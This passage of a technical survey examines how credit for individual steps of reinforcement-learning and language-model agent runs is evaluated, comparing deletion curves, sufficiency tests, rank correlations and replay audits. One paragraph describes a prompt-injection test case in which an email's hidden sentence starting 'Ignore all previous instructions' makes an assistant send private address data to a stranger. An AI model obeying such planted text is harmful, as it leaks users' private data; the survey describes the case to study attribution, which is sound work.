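The score also tests only one window, not the whole ordering. In the four-step run, X and Y choose the same window at every width: the login alone, then the login and the first search, then the login and both searches. With null actions and the other steps held fixed, both methods score 1.33, 0.63 and 0.23 at these widths, and 0 when the window is the whole run, even though their deletion and insertion areas differ.

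Cheng and colleagues computed the score on 500 runs, with windows of 10 to 40 percent, in eight environments ranging from simulated robots to driving and network defence. Their mask scored about as well as the original StateMask and took 16.8 percent less time to train. Both beat a random choice of steps in every environment, but this baseline is easy to beat because the masks learn from random actions and the test uses them too. The comparison did not include a credit method built on a different replacement, which would start at a disadvantage.

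A second experiment avoids this problem. Cheng and colleagues kept their retraining procedure fixed and changed only how they chose the steps to restart from. A driving agent's reward rose from 10.3 to 17.0 with the mask's steps and to 11.7 with random ones. For an agent that disguises malware from a detector, the success rate rose from 42 percent to 58 percent with the mask's steps and to 49 percent with random ones, with standard deviations of about 8 points. The choice hardly mattered for the simulated robots. A one-legged hopping robot, for example, reached a final reward of 3,664 with the mask's steps and 3,649 with random ones.

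These gains show that the ranking is useful, but a good place to restart is not necessarily a step that deserves credit. Cheng and colleagues point out that an agent may already act optimally at a decisive step, in which case restarting there teaches it little.

The ranking also exposed a flaw in the malware agent's environment. The agent sometimes repeated one action several times in a row and received a similar reward each time, but the mask gave high importance only to the first of these actions. The reward function compared each new state with the initial state instead of the previous one. After Cheng and colleagues corrected this and increased the intermediate rewards, a newly trained agent succeeded 72 percent of the time.

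*MAGIC-MASK* (2025) extends the approach to several agents that learn together. It also randomises actions at the steps each method picks and measures the loss of reward, but it uses "fidelity" to mean how similarly different agents behave when the experimenter masks the same critical states. In Connect 4 it scores 0.91 on this measure, compared with 0.78 for StateMask. The paper also counts *smaller* reward losses in its favour, although larger losses are better when testing whether a method found the critical steps. Small losses may just mean that the agent recovers well.

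Researchers can also randomise the steps that a method scores as unimportant. In *A Survey on Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Cheng, Yu and Xing (2025) describe this as the dual of the usual test and treat little change in performance as the good result. This test corresponds to sufficiency.

### Masking what the agent sees

An explanation of a reinforcement learning agent can also rank the parts of a single observation. *XRL-Bench* (Xiong, Hu and colleagues, 2024) compared seven methods that do this. In its Lunar Lander environment, the state at each moment is eight numbers, and an explanation rates how much each number influenced the agent's choice of action.

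Two of their scores replace features with zeros and check how often the agent still chooses the same action. Low agreement is good when the most important features are zeroed, and high agreement is good when the least important ones are. Two more scores add a little random noise to the most or least important features and measure how far the model's predicted value moves. Each of the four scores is the area under a curve that covers every possible number of altered features.

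TabularSHAP, introduced by Xiong and colleagues, had the best result in seven of eight comparisons across four environments when the replacement values were zeros, but was mediocre when they were noise. On Lunar Lander, it ranked first on both scores with zeros and fifth on both with noise, while TabularLIME ranked fifth with zeros and first with noise. Xiong and colleagues attribute this to the imprecision of small perturbations. But the two pairs of scores also differ in what they measure (the chosen action or the predicted value), so the replacement alone may not explain the reversal.

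The benchmark also favors methods that can give negative scores. For these methods, Xiong and colleagues sorted the features both by signed value and by absolute value, and reported the better result. Two of the seven methods produce only positive scores, so there was only one order to test for each.

*XRL-Bench* tests explanations in reinforcement learning by masking features of the state rather than time steps. It can therefore show that an agent used its altitude in deciding to fire an engine, but not whether firing the engine at that moment helped the landing.

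### The shortest chain that still gives the answer

Steps are easier to remove from reasoning chains than from agent runs, because there is no environment to restore. In *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations*, Nikankin, Tutek and colleagues (2026) looked for the smallest part of a chain that still leads to the right answer. They tested five open-weight reasoning models on mathematics problems and treated each sentence as a step.

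They keep a subset of the steps, add a phrase such as "So the answer is", and sample five completions. Their "sufficiency" is the share of completions that give the correct answer, so higher is better here. The added phrase makes the model answer at once, so it has little chance to redo the missing steps.

A single sentence that states the answer would pass this test perfectly. To rule that out, Nikankin and colleagues first deleted every step that was sufficient by itself. They also required the remaining text to be plausible for the model. Their measure of this, attainability, is 1 for the full chain and 0 for giving the answer immediately after the problem. They kept only problems the model usually got wrong without reasoning, and only the shortest opening part of each chain that was enough for the answer.

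The search then tries removing steps one at a time, least important first, and keeps a removal if sufficiency and attainability both stay at 0.8 or above. Nikankin and colleagues compared three ways to rank the steps. One used gradients inside the model to estimate how strongly each step influenced later ones, another had Gemini 2.5 Pro rank the steps by reading them, and the third was random.

| Ranking | Share of steps left at the end (range over ten comparisons) |
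|---|---|
| Gradients inside the model | 18 to 31% |
| Random | 22 to 33% |
| Judge reading the text | 31 to 43% |

The gradient ranking left fewer steps than the random one in nine of the ten combinations of model and dataset. The judge's ranking did worse than random in all ten, by 5 to 12 points. This is some of the clearest evidence that a step can look important to a reader without the answer depending on it. The comparison is somewhat uneven, though, because the judge and gradient methods each discarded a batch of steps before the search began, while the random version tested every step individually.

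Each check is also noisy. A subset that gives the right answer 60 percent of the time will get at least four out of five right about one time in three. The search makes many checks, so it will remove some steps by chance.

The search is a weak test of a ranking because it undoes any removal that goes too far. With the same 0.8 threshold on the four-step run, the search using X's ranking removes the format check, then the second search, and stops with the login and the first search. Using Y's ranking, it removes the second search, fails to remove the first, then removes the format check and ends with the same two steps. All 24 orders leave the login and one search. A plain sufficiency test at $k = 2$ has no such correction, so it penalizes Y for ranking the format check too high. The order affects the final number of steps only if a chain contains minimal sets of different sizes, or if chance,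 attainability or harmful steps interfere.

Nikankin and colleagues also trained a small classifier to recognise important steps from the model's internal activations. It was right at least 80 percent of the time, compared with at most 60 percent for Gemini and 50 percent for guessing. The labels came from the gradient-based search, which may favour a classifier with access to the model's internals, so the team repeated the test with other labels. If the result holds for agents, a credit method that reads only the transcript may miss information in the agent's activations.

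### Necessary steps and truncated chains

In *Causal Sufficiency and Necessity Improves Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2025) took their definitions of sufficiency and necessity from the theory of causation. They call a chain sufficient if imposing it turns a wrong answer into a right one, and a step necessary if corrupting it turns a right answer into a wrong one. The probability of necessity and sufficiency (PNS) is the probability that the original chain succeeds and the chain with the corrupted step fails.

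In practice, they first check that the chain gives the correct answer. For each step, they generate an alternative and $k$ new continuations, which have to differ in meaning from the original steps. A second model rates each new chain $\bar{S}^{(i)}$ with a score $V$, and

$$\text{PNS} \approx 1 - \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} V(\bar{S}^{(i)}).$$

They then prune the steps that score below a threshold. The continuation must not return to the original reasoning, so the model cannot repeat what the experimenter removed. The score therefore shows whether there is another way to reach the answer from that point.

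If $V$ were 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, and if the original chain always succeeded, this formula would give the leave-one-out effect with the later steps regenerated. If the original run sometimes fails, the formula overstates the effect. For example, with the other steps held fixed, each search in the four-step run would get $1 - 0.95 = 0.05$ instead of 0. In the experiments, $V$ also covers coherence and logical integrity, so the result depends partly on a model's judgement.

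On MATH-500, a set of competition problems, one version of the pruning method cut the average chain from 50.3 steps to 11.0, while accuracy rose from 87.6 to 94.3 percent. The procedure uses the correct answer to decide which chains to prune, so the higher accuracy is not independent evidence that the removed steps were harmful. On AIME, a harder competition, another version removed only 0.2 of 12.5 steps on average, and accuracy still rose from 16.7 to 26.7 percent, a gain that pruning can hardly explain.

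The simplest removal is to cut the chain off. Swaroop, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in *LIFT*, call this truncation faithfulness and credit the idea to Lanham and colleagues, who proposed it in 2023. For a question $q$, a chain $r_1,\dots,r_n$ and the model's answer $a$, the score of step $i$ is

$$s_i = \log p(a \mid q, r_1,\dots,r_n) - \log p(a \mid q, r_1,\dots,r_{i-1}).$$

The experimenter removes step $i$ and everything after it, so the remaining steps are always a history that really occurred. However, $s_i$ then measures the combined effect of step $i$ and all later steps. With success probabilities instead of logarithms, the truncation scores in the four-step run are 0.85 for the login, 0.85 for the first search, and 0.05 for each of the last two steps. The login scores 0.85 only because removing it also removes the searches.

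The difference between neighbouring scores, $s_i - s_{i+1}$, is the gain from revealing a single step. Qian and colleagues compute this gain for an agent's next action.

Swaroop and colleagues compared truncation with two ways of replacing a step by an irrelevant fact. After the replacement, the model either rewrites the rest of the chain or the later steps stay unchanged, which they call static faithfulness. For Qwen3-8B on school mathematics problems, the average scores were 3.47 for truncation, 0.58 with a rewritten continuation and 0.43 with the original one. Truncation scores higher because it removes more. The order of the other two is less reliable. Swaroop and colleagues expect rewriting to give higher scores because the model can go in a new direction, but for Mistral-7B on another set of arithmetic problems, the static score was 2.05 and the rewriting score was 1.04, perhaps because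 the model often recovered when it was free to continue.

They also trained the models to score higher. The training examples were chains in which an irrelevant fact had made the original answer less likely, so the models partly learned to be thrown off by irrelevant facts. When training put no weight on correct answers, Qwen3-8B's score with a rewritten continuation rose to 3.14, but its accuracy was only 39 percent. With the recommended weight, the score was 1.33 and accuracy was 87 percent. Truncation scores also rose, which greater sensitivity to irrelevant facts would not obviously explain. Still, the trade-off shows that a high average removal score can be a sign of fragility and is little evidence of whether a credit method ranked the steps correctly.

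### Actions, sentences and tools

For agents that act in an environment, *TrajEvolve* comes closest to a removal test with a real outcome. It replays household tasks without a given step and without any steps it has already found redundant, so it doesn't discard both of two interchangeable steps. In the four-step run, apart from the small effect of chance, it would label the first search redundant and the second necessary. But the two searches are equally useful, so the labels depend on which one it tests first.

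*TrajEvolve* also records which later actions stop working when a step is missing. In its knife example, removing either of two steps left every later action executable, but the task failed. Checking only whether the rest of the run still executes would miss such steps.

Qian and colleagues explain a single action of a language-model agent. They use the likelihood gain to find the most influential parts of the history, then add up the drop and hold scores of each sentence inside those parts. Drop is deletion for one sentence, and hold is sufficiency with the sign reversed. For an action $a$, a sentence $s$ and a context $C$ that contains it, the terms with the full context cancel:

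$$\text{drop} + \text{hold} = \log p(a \mid s) - \log p(a \mid C \setminus s).$$

The score therefore compares the sentence alone with everything except the sentence. A sentence that repeats information from elsewhere scores low. If we apply the same sum to single steps of the four-step run, using success instead of log-probability, the login scores −0.05, the format check −0.75 and each search −0.85. This ranking is the same as Y's and has the same weakness.

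In one test case, a user asks an assistant only to read an email. The email contains a hidden instruction to send private address data to a stranger, and the assistant obeys. The method identifies the email and the sentence in it that begins with "Ignore all previous instructions". This usefully explains why the assistant leaked the data, but the outcome measured is the likelihood of one recorded action, not success at the task.

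Drop and hold produce the attribution, so they cannot independently test it. Qian and colleagues instead asked five people to mark the sentences most likely to have contributed to the action, and kept those that all five marked. The method's top-scored sentence was among them 93.75 percent of the time, compared with 81.25 percent for leave-one-out scores. These figures are consistent with 15 and 13 hits out of 16, a difference of two. Agreement with annotators measures plausibility, so the experiment does not establish whether the method is faithful.

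*AgentSHAP* (Horovicz, 2025) removes whole tools. An agent using GPT-4o-mini answers the same request with different subsets of its tools, and each subset is scored by how similar its response is to the response with every tool available. *AgentSHAP* uses these scores to estimate a Shapley value for each tool. With eight tools, this takes about 130 runs instead of the 256 needed to test every subset.

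Removing the tool with the highest Shapley value lowered the similarity by 0.67 on average, while removing the tool with the lowest value lowered it by 0.05. The test is easy, however, because the requests were simple, such as a calculation or a stock price, and one tool was obviously right for each. The test also partly repeats measurements used in the ranking, because the Shapley estimate always includes the effect of removing each tool by itself. Similarity is also only a rough measure of success, since a response with a wrong number can closely resemble the original, and a correct answer in different words may not.

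Removing a tool blocks every call to it, so a tool is a coarser unit than a step. This can be an advantage. If both searches in the four-step run use the same search tool, removing the tool causes a drop of 0.80 and reveals a dependence that removing either search alone would hide. But it does not show which call mattered. Horovicz lists the order of calls as a limitation, along with the combined effects of several tools, which are not scored separately.

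### Which tests concern the final outcome

Few of these studies meet both requirements for a direct test of step credit. The outcome must be success or reward at the end of the run, and the experiment must score rankings of steps, so that a better ranking gets a better result.

| Study | What changes | Outcome measured | Scores rankings of steps? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheng and colleagues (*RICE*) | actions in one window | total reward | yes |
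| *MAGIC-MASK* | actions at critical steps | total reward | yes |
| Nikankin and colleagues | reasoning steps | correct answer | yes |
| *TrajEvolve* | actions | task success | no, it produces credit |
| Yu and colleagues | reasoning steps | a model's rating of the new chain | no, it prunes chains |
| Swaroop and colleagues | reasoning steps | likelihood of the original answer | no, it scores models |
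| Xiong and colleagues | features of one state | next action or predicted value | no, it ranks features |
| Qian and colleagues | sentences | likelihood of one action | no, it uses human labels |
| Horovicz | tools | similarity to the original response | no, it ranks tools |

The first two cover conventional reinforcement learning agents, and the third covers mathematical reasoning. As of December 2026, no published study seems to report deletion or insertion areas over the steps of a language-model agent's run.

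The nearest examples apply the curves to units other than steps. *SkillShapley* removes blocks of instructions from an agent's written skill, and *Agents that Matter* removes whole agents from a team. In the team experiments, Myerson values, which are related to Shapley values, gave exactly the same removal curve as Shapley values in 42 of 47 settings.

*Attributing Emergence in Million-Agent Systems* (2026) computes deletion areas over the members of simulated societies, where higher is better. In an economic simulation, its method scored 0.516, sampled Shapley values 0.524 and a random order 0.174. In a simulated social network, the society-wide measure barely depended on which few agents were replaced, and all three principled methods got the same area. A long agent run with many interchangeable steps could produce a similar tie.

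## Rank correlation with measured effects

A deletion or insertion curve takes its order of steps from the credit method and replays the run in that order. An experimenter can also start from the other end, by measuring the effect of each step without looking at any credit, and then asking whether the credit puts the steps in the same order. Haiyue Zhang tested step credit this way, using replay with four alternatives to each original action. If $p_t(a)$ is the success rate after action $a$ at step $t$, the measured effect is

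$$A_t = p_t(\text{original}) - \frac{1}{4}\sum_{k=1}^{4} p_t(\text{alternative}_k).$$

The original action needs replays too, because one recorded success or failure says little about how often that action leads to success.

The list of measured effects is the reference. It can hold contrasts like this one, leave-one-out effects or Shapley values.

### Agreement in order

Spearman's rho compares ranks. The experimenter replaces each credit and each effect by its rank within the run, and gives tied steps the average of the ranks they occupy. If $r_i$ is the rank of step $i$ by credit and $s_i$ its rank by effect, then

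$$\rho = \frac{\sum_i (r_i-\bar r)(s_i-\bar s)}{\sqrt{\sum_i (r_i-\bar r)^2\,\sum_i (s_i-\bar s)^2}}.$$

In the four-step run, method X gives steps A to D the ranks 4, 3, 2 and 1, where 4 is the highest. The leave-one-out effects are 0.80, 0, 0 and 0.05, so their ranks are 4, 1.5, 1.5 and 3. The numerator of $\rho$ is $2.25 - 0.5 + 0.5 - 0.75 = 1.5$, the two sums of squares are 5 and 4.5, and $\rho = 1.5/\sqrt{22.5} = 0.32$. The shortcut in many textbooks, $1 - 6\sum d_i^2/(n^3-n)$, where $d_i$ is the difference in ranks, gives 0.35 here because it is exact only without ties.

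Kendall's tau looks at pairs of steps. A pair is concordant if credit and effect put its two steps in the same order, and discordant if they put them in opposite orders. The version called tau-b corrects for ties:

$$\tau_b = \frac{\text{concordant} - \text{discordant}}{\sqrt{(P - T_{\text{credit}})(P - T_{\text{effect}})}},$$

where $P = n(n-1)/2$ is the number of pairs and each $T$ counts the pairs that are tied in that list. Of the six pairs in the run, X orders the three that contain the login correctly and gets two wrong, B–D and C–D. The leave-one-out effects tie B with C. So $\tau_b = 1/\sqrt{6 \times 5} = 0.18$.

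### Agreement in size

Spearman's rho and Kendall's tau depend only on the order of the credit scores. *Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution* (2026) points out that any strictly increasing transformation of the scores leaves both unchanged. Neither can therefore show that a method gives a step ten times too much credit.

Pearson's correlation applies the same formula as Spearman's, but to the raw numbers instead of their ranks. It is higher when credit rises in proportion to the effects, but it doesn't depend on the overall scale, so doubling every credit leaves it unchanged.

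Squared error does test the scale. Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, replaced an earlier correlation measure with one they call infidelity. For steps, let $R$ be a randomly chosen set of steps to replace and $c_i$ the credit of step $i$. Then

$$\text{infidelity} = \mathbb{E}_R\Bigl[\Bigl(\sum_{i \in R} c_i - \bigl[v(\text{all}) - v(\text{all} \setminus R)\bigr]\Bigr)^2\Bigr],$$

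and a low value is good. If $R$ always contains exactly one step, and every step is equally likely, infidelity is the mean squared error against the leave-one-out effects.

### The choice of reference reverses the verdict

The four measures give the following results for X and Y:

| Measure | X, leave-one-out | Y, leave-one-out | X, Shapley | Y, Shapley |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spearman's rho | 0.32 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.33 |
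| Kendall's tau-b | 0.18 | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.20 |
| Pearson | 0.82 | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.97 |
| Mean squared error (low is good) | 0.051 | 0.002 | 0.007 | 0.022 |

Y ranks the steps in the same order as the leave-one-out effects, and X ranks them in almost the same order as the Shapley values. The credits and the run are the same in both comparisons. The better match changes from Y to X only because of the two searches, which rank below the format check by leave-one-out effect and above it by Shapley value. The replacement rule also matters, since X's rho falls to −0.32 when the effects are measured by redrawing a step instead of replacing it with a null action.

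Y has the higher Pearson correlation under both references. The login's effect is much larger than the others, so the correlation depends mostly on how far a method sets the login apart from the other steps, and Y sets it further apart than X does. Squared error against the Shapley values favors X, because Y gives the login 0.80 and its Shapley value is only 0.53. A single reported "correlation with replay" therefore depends on the choice of reference and the choice of statistic, and on this run either choice can change which method scores better.

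Infidelity has a similar problem, because whether X or Y scores better depends on how steps are replaced. Y has the lower error when one step is replaced at a time. If each step has a 50% chance of being replaced, infidelity is 0.046 for X and 0.063 for Y. Y does worse here mainly because it predicts a fall of only 0.10 when both searches are replaced, and the actual fall is 0.80.

Yeh and colleagues proved that if the experimenter perturbs one feature at a time, the explanation with the lowest infidelity is occlusion, the leave-one-out effect. If the distribution of perturbations instead favours very small and very large sets of features, the best explanation is the Shapley value. The formula for this distribution gives infinite weight to removing every feature, which in practice forces the values to add up to the total fall. Each attribution method is therefore the best possible one under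 a test built to match it.

Some high rank correlations are circular. A credit method that computes leave-one-out effects will score 1 against leave-one-out effects, even if they are a poor measure of credit. If it also uses the same replays as the reference, it will score 1 even when both lists are pure noise. The correlation is informative when the method works differently and takes less compute, such as by reading the transcript, and the experimenter wants to know how well it approximates replay. Credit computed from a separate batch of replays is a useful upper benchmark for that comparison.

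### Steps with no effect

In a long run, many steps may change nothing. Suppose 3 steps out of 30 have distinct nonzero effects and the other 27 have an effect of exactly zero. If a method ranks the three correctly at the top and gives the rest small, arbitrary, distinct credits, its rho is 0.52 and its tau-b is 0.44. If it instead gives the other 27 exactly zero, it scores 1.00 on both.

The first method loses points because it distinguishes between steps that the reference leaves tied. It scores even lower with real replays, because noise breaks the ties in the reference too. If the three large effects stay on top and the other 27 fall in random order, the expected rho is 0.27. A method can therefore find every step that mattered and still get a low rho on a long run. Counting agreement only among untied pairs helps when the ties are exact, but the experimenter then has to report how many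 pairs are left.

Rank correlation is undefined when all the values in either list are the same, because the formula becomes zero divided by zero. This happens when a method such as GRPO gives every step of a run the same credit, or when every replay fails whatever the action, which makes the reference values equal. Zhang and *Tensor Network Datamodels* both record such correlations as undefined. Entering them as zero would change the average. If six runs have a rho of 0.5 and four have none, the average is 0.5 over the defined runs but 0.3 with zeros filled in. Leaving out the undefined runs means the average describes only the runs that remain. Coarse scores lose the most runs, because a judge that can only answer −1, 0 or 1 will often give all the measured steps of a short run the same score.

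Mahale shows that the treatment of inert steps can change the rank correlation. In a trial on synthetic runs, his code ranked steps by the share of their effect that passed through later steps. It first gave steps with no effect a share of zero, although the share of a zero effect is undefined. Excluding those steps, 80 of 240, raised tau-b from 0.698 to 0.855.

### Combining runs

To combine runs, an evaluator can put all their steps into one list and compute a single correlation, or compute a correlation within each run and take the mean or median. The two results can have opposite signs. Suppose a method orders the steps backwards in each of two three-step runs, and every effect and every credit in the second run is larger than any in the first. The correlation within each run is −1, but the pooled rho is 0.54.

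A method can raise its pooled correlation by identifying which runs contain large effects, which helps in choosing runs to inspect but not in finding the step that mattered within a run. Pooling can also lower the score of a method that assigns credit well. If credit adds up to a final reward of 1, an average step gets 0.10 in a ten-step run and 0.02 in a fifty-step run, even if their effects are equal. Zhang reports a pooled rho of 0.33 between two independent sets of replays and a median within-run rho of 0.60, though the median covers only the runs where rho was defined.

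Within a run, the position of a step is a confounder. Early steps may tend to have large effects because later steps depend on them, or late steps because they carry out the decision. A method that has learned only this pattern will correlate with the reference. X could be such a method. It ranks the steps A, B, C, D, the order in which they happened, so a rule that always gives earlier steps more credit would also score 0.95 against the Shapley values. The type of action can also be a confounder, for example if the method favours every command that picks something up.

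A permutation test estimates how often chance alone would produce a correlation at least as high as the one observed. The experimenter shuffles the credits among the measured steps of each run, recomputes the summary, and repeats this thousands of times. The p-value is the share of shuffles whose summary is at least as high as that of the real credits. For X against the Shapley values, 2 of the 24 possible shuffles reach 0.95, so $p = 0.083$. Y's perfect correlation with the leave-one-out effects has the same p-value, because swapping its two equal credits leaves the correlation unchanged. A single run of four steps gives little evidence, so Zhang tests the median over many runs.

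The permutation test assumes that, if the credit carried no information, any step could have received any of the scores. This assumption fails when credit depends on a step's position, because shuffling the scores also removes their link to position. A small p-value then shows that credit is associated with the measured effects, but the method may have learned only that early steps matter. A direct check is to score simple rules on the same steps, such as ranking them earliest first, latest first or longest output first. Mahale has published a plan for a stricter test but has not yet reported data. It would check whether the rankings still favour recent or wordy steps after accounting for their causal rank.

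Some experimenters use a single shuffled copy of the credit as a control and report how far the real credit beats it. The margin depends partly on the luck of that one shuffle. Shuffling the scores across all steps before selecting those with measured effects can also change the number of ties among the selected scores, especially when the scores are coarse, and this changes how much agreement can arise by chance.

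### Noise in the reference

Measured effects come from a limited number of replays. With $R$ replays per action and success rates near one half, each rate has a variance of $0.25/R$. The contrast between the original action and the mean of four alternatives then has a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.25}{R} + \frac{1}{4}\cdot\frac{0.25}{R}},$$

which is about 0.14 for $R = 16$. Many steps have smaller effects than that. To measure an effect of 0.05 at two standard errors, the experimenter would need 500 replays per action, or 2,500 for one step.

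The four-step run is easier because its success rates are mostly close to 0 or 1. Even so, with 16 replays for each leave-one-out run, the format check ranks above a given search only 57 percent of the time. They tie 25 percent of the time, and the search ranks higher the other 18 percent.

For Pearson's correlation there is a formula for the damage, which Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse (2026), in *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution*, trace to Charles Spearman's work of 1904:

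$$r_{\text{measured}} = \frac{r_{\text{true}}}{\sqrt{1 + \lambda/R}}.$$

Here $\lambda$ is the noise variance with a single replay, divided by the variance of the true effects across steps. The noise must be independent of the credit. If the true effects have a standard deviation of 0.10 and the contrast has the noise it would have near even odds, $\lambda$ is 31 and 16 replays give a factor of 0.58, so a perfect credit method would score 0.58. Reaching 0.90 would take about 133 replays per action. Measuring more steps makes the estimate of the reduced correlation more precise but does not raise the correlation.

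The formula is only a rough guide for rank correlations. Vary and colleagues convert Pearson to Spearman with $\rho = \frac{6}{\pi}\arcsin(r/2)$, which holds if the two quantities are jointly Gaussian. That was a good approximation for the trained models they studied. Step effects are far from Gaussian when many are zero and a few are large, and noise can then raise rho as well as lower it. With 16 replays for each leave-one-out run, Y's expected rho in the example falls from 1.00 to 0.80, but X's rises from 0.32 to 0.51. X's rises because noise sometimes lifts a search's measured effect above the format check's, which matches X's mistaken ranking. The gap between the methods shrinks, so a noisy reference makes credit methods look more alike than they are.

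A split-half check measures the noise directly. The experimenter splits each action's replays in half, computes the effects from each half, and correlates the two lists. In the Pearson example above, two halves of eight replays would correlate at 0.20. The standard correction for doubling the sample, $2r/(1+r)$, gives 0.34 as the correlation between two full sets of 16. Its square root, 0.58, is the ceiling for a perfect method, which matches the formula. Without such a check, a rho of 0.3 could result from poor credit or a poor reference. Moghaddasi (2026), in *Measuring Counterfactual Credit in a Replayable Wildfire-Suppression Benchmark*, found the reference too noisy to judge the order of actions, so graded only the size of the credit.

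### Shared random numbers

Replays become more informative if the original action and its alternative meet the same luck. For two outcomes $G$ and $G'$,

$$\operatorname{Var}(G - G') = \operatorname{Var}(G) + \operatorname{Var}(G') - 2\operatorname{Cov}(G, G').$$

Using the same random numbers in both replays usually makes their outcomes positively correlated, which makes the difference between them less noisy. In a simulator, the variance of Moghaddasi's one-step credit was 934 times larger with separate random draws for the fire than with shared ones.

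Language models benefit less from sharing random numbers, because their contexts differ after the changed step. For two distributions over 32 tokens that differed by 0.18 in total variation (the largest gap in the probability they give to any set of tokens), Mahale found that the same random number picked the same token 41 percent of the time. Maximal coupling, the best possible scheme, raises this to 82 percent, but it needs the token probabilities from both replays, which requires an extra pass through the model per step. With vocabularies of up to 100,000 tokens, the rate for plain sharing fell as low as 0.4 percent, while the rate for maximal coupling stayed at 82 percent. These figures come from artificial distributions, and Mahale has not yet tried either scheme on a language model.

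Sharing random numbers also requires restoring the state of the random generator. In *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) saved 24 states of an agent benchmark in which tools fail at random, and continued each one with a fixed script in place of a model. Five copies of each saved state always agreed with one another, but the copies differed from the original run in 9 of the 24 states when 5 percent of tool calls failed, and in 20 when 20 percent did. They differed because the snapshot had not recorded how far the original run had advanced through its sequence of random numbers. After that position was restored, every copy matched the original run.

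A split-half check would have missed this fault because all the copies shared it, but comparing an unedited replay with the live run catches it. The final grade was the same in every case, so it is unclear how much such differences would change the measured effects.

### One reference for many methods

Rank correlation has a practical advantage over curves because its reference does not depend on the credit being tested. For a 30-step run at 16 replays per estimate, the full set of leave-one-out effects takes 496 replays, the same as one deletion curve. Those replays can then be used to score any number of credit methods, including ones invented later. Computing both curves for ten methods would take about 9,300 replays, if the curves share only their end points. The four-alternative contrast takes 2,400 replays for the run, but these also need to be run only once. Of these references, Shapley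 values take the most replays, since every sampled order of restoring the steps requires as many estimates as an insertion curve.

The saving comes at a price. Leave-one-out effects contain no information about combinations of steps, which the later points of a curve do test.

### Random sets of steps

The linear datamodeling score lies between the two approaches. Park, Georgiev and colleagues (2023) introduced it in *TRAK* to evaluate estimates of how much each training example contributed to a model's output. They considered using leave-one-out effects or Shapley values as the reference, but found that both took too much computation at scale. Instead, they trained models on random subsets of the data and checked whether subsets whose examples had higher total attribution scores produced models with higher outputs.

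Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, moved the score to the parts of a prompt. They delete random sets of sentences and measure how likely the model still finds its original response. The step version replaces random sets of steps. If $S_1,\dots,S_m$ are the sets that the experimenter keeps, then

$$\text{LDS} = \rho\Bigl(\bigl\{v(S_j)\bigr\},\ \Bigl\{\textstyle\sum_{i \in S_j} c_i\Bigr\}\Bigr),$$

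where $\rho$ is Spearman's correlation over the $m$ sets. As with leave-one-out effects, one batch of replays serves every method. The score also tests combinations, so it registers that losing both searches is a disaster.

For the four-step run, all the sets of each size are few enough to use without sampling:

| Sets kept | X | Y |
|---|---|---|
| Every single step | −0.77 | 0.27 |
| Every pair | 0.68 | 0.64 |
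| Every set of three | 0.32 | 1.00 |
| All 16 sets | 0.79 | 0.87 |

Keeping three of four steps is the same as leaving one out, so that row repeats the earlier rho. X leads only on pairs, and only slightly. A compromise between the two references therefore does not give a neutral comparison, and the set size is another choice to fix in advance.

No credit method can score 1 on the pairs, because no sum of credits can match both of the following results. A login with a search beats a login with a format check, so the search must have more credit than the format check. But a search with a format check (0.15) beats two searches (0.10), so the format check must have more credit than a search. *Tensor Network Datamodels* makes the same point about training data, where sums of single scores can misrank subsets that a direct prediction ranks perfectly. A low score may therefore be due to the assumption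 that contributions add up.

In long runs, ties can also dominate the ranking. If five steps are essential and each step has a 50 percent chance of being kept, only one set in 32 keeps all five. About 97 out of 100 sets would therefore fail almost regardless of the other steps, and those failures would tie. Raising the chance of keeping each step to 90 percent preserves all five in 59 percent of sets.

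*RL-IF* (2026) used the score in reinforcement learning, on simulated walking robots. It removed 100 random subsets of 4,096 training records each, retrained the agent without each subset, and reported Pearson and Spearman correlations with the change in performance. This tests what the agent learns from a record, whereas step credit concerns a step's effect on its own run.

With a fixed number of replays, the experimenter also has to choose between testing more sets and replaying each set more times. Vary and colleagues show that with plain averaging, a few replays per set make the correlation too low, while many replays leave too few sets. They instead run each set at least twice, estimate the noise from the differences between repeats, and subtract it from the variance of the measured outcomes. On three standard models, this reproduced the usual five-run score with one-half to one-fifth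 as many retrainings. Their procedure returns 0 when the estimated signal variance is zero or negative, which for agent runs would make undefined cases look like failures.

A small number of sets also biases Spearman's rho. With $M$ sets and no ties, the corrected value is

$$\frac{(M+1)\,\rho - 3\tau}{M-2},$$

where $\tau$ is Kendall's tau. In one image-classification test, this correction made 32 subsets as accurate as 96 without it. Success rates from a handful of replays take few distinct values, so agent experiments will often violate the no-ties condition.

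The linear datamodeling score can be circular as well. Park and colleagues note that one maximises it by measuring many random subsets and fitting the scores to the results by regression. Cohen-Wang and colleagues do this for prompts, and in one example needed only 32 random deletions for a text of 98 sentences, because few sentences mattered and their effects were nearly additive. An experimenter who fits step credit this way has to test it on sets of steps not used in the fit. Even then, the fitted credit has an advantage over other methods if the test sets have the same sizes and replacement rule as the sets used for fitting.

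## What replay audits of step credit have found

Two large studies from 2026 compare credit with replay results. Zhang tested credit for the steps of a language-model agent, and Moghaddasi tested credit for the actions of a simulated firefighting team. In both, the credit matched replay poorly, but the replays were too noisy to rank most steps or actions.

### Zhang's audit of household tasks

Zhang collected 50 runs of Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model from 2024, in ALFWorld, the text game that *TrajEvolve* also uses. Each run lasts at most 50 turns and ends in success or failure. At each turn, Zhang replayed the agent's own action and four alternatives, three times each.

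The alternatives came from the agent itself, which had up to 300 draws to produce four different valid actions. It failed at 13 percent of turns, so those turns have no measured effect. Most were turns where the agent gave its action a very high probability. For Llama-3.1-8B, a model of similar size, the share of unmeasured turns was 27 percent.

Zhang tested two kinds of credit. One came from a judge, Qwen2.5-72B, which read the whole run, including the outcome, and marked each step 1, 0 or −1. The other was an adaptation of the hindsight likelihoods of Tan and colleagues. If $\ell_t$ is the average log-probability that the agent's model gives to the words in an action once it has seen how the run ended, the credit is

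$$\rho_t = \text{clip}_{[0.8,\,1.2]}\left(\frac{q_t}{\text{mean of } q \text{ over the run}}\right), \qquad q_t = e^{\ell_t/5},$$

where the clip keeps the result between 0.8 and 1.2. Zhang's extra line in the prompt gave the actual outcome, which was usually failure, instead of a successful final state, so the results may not carry over to the original method.

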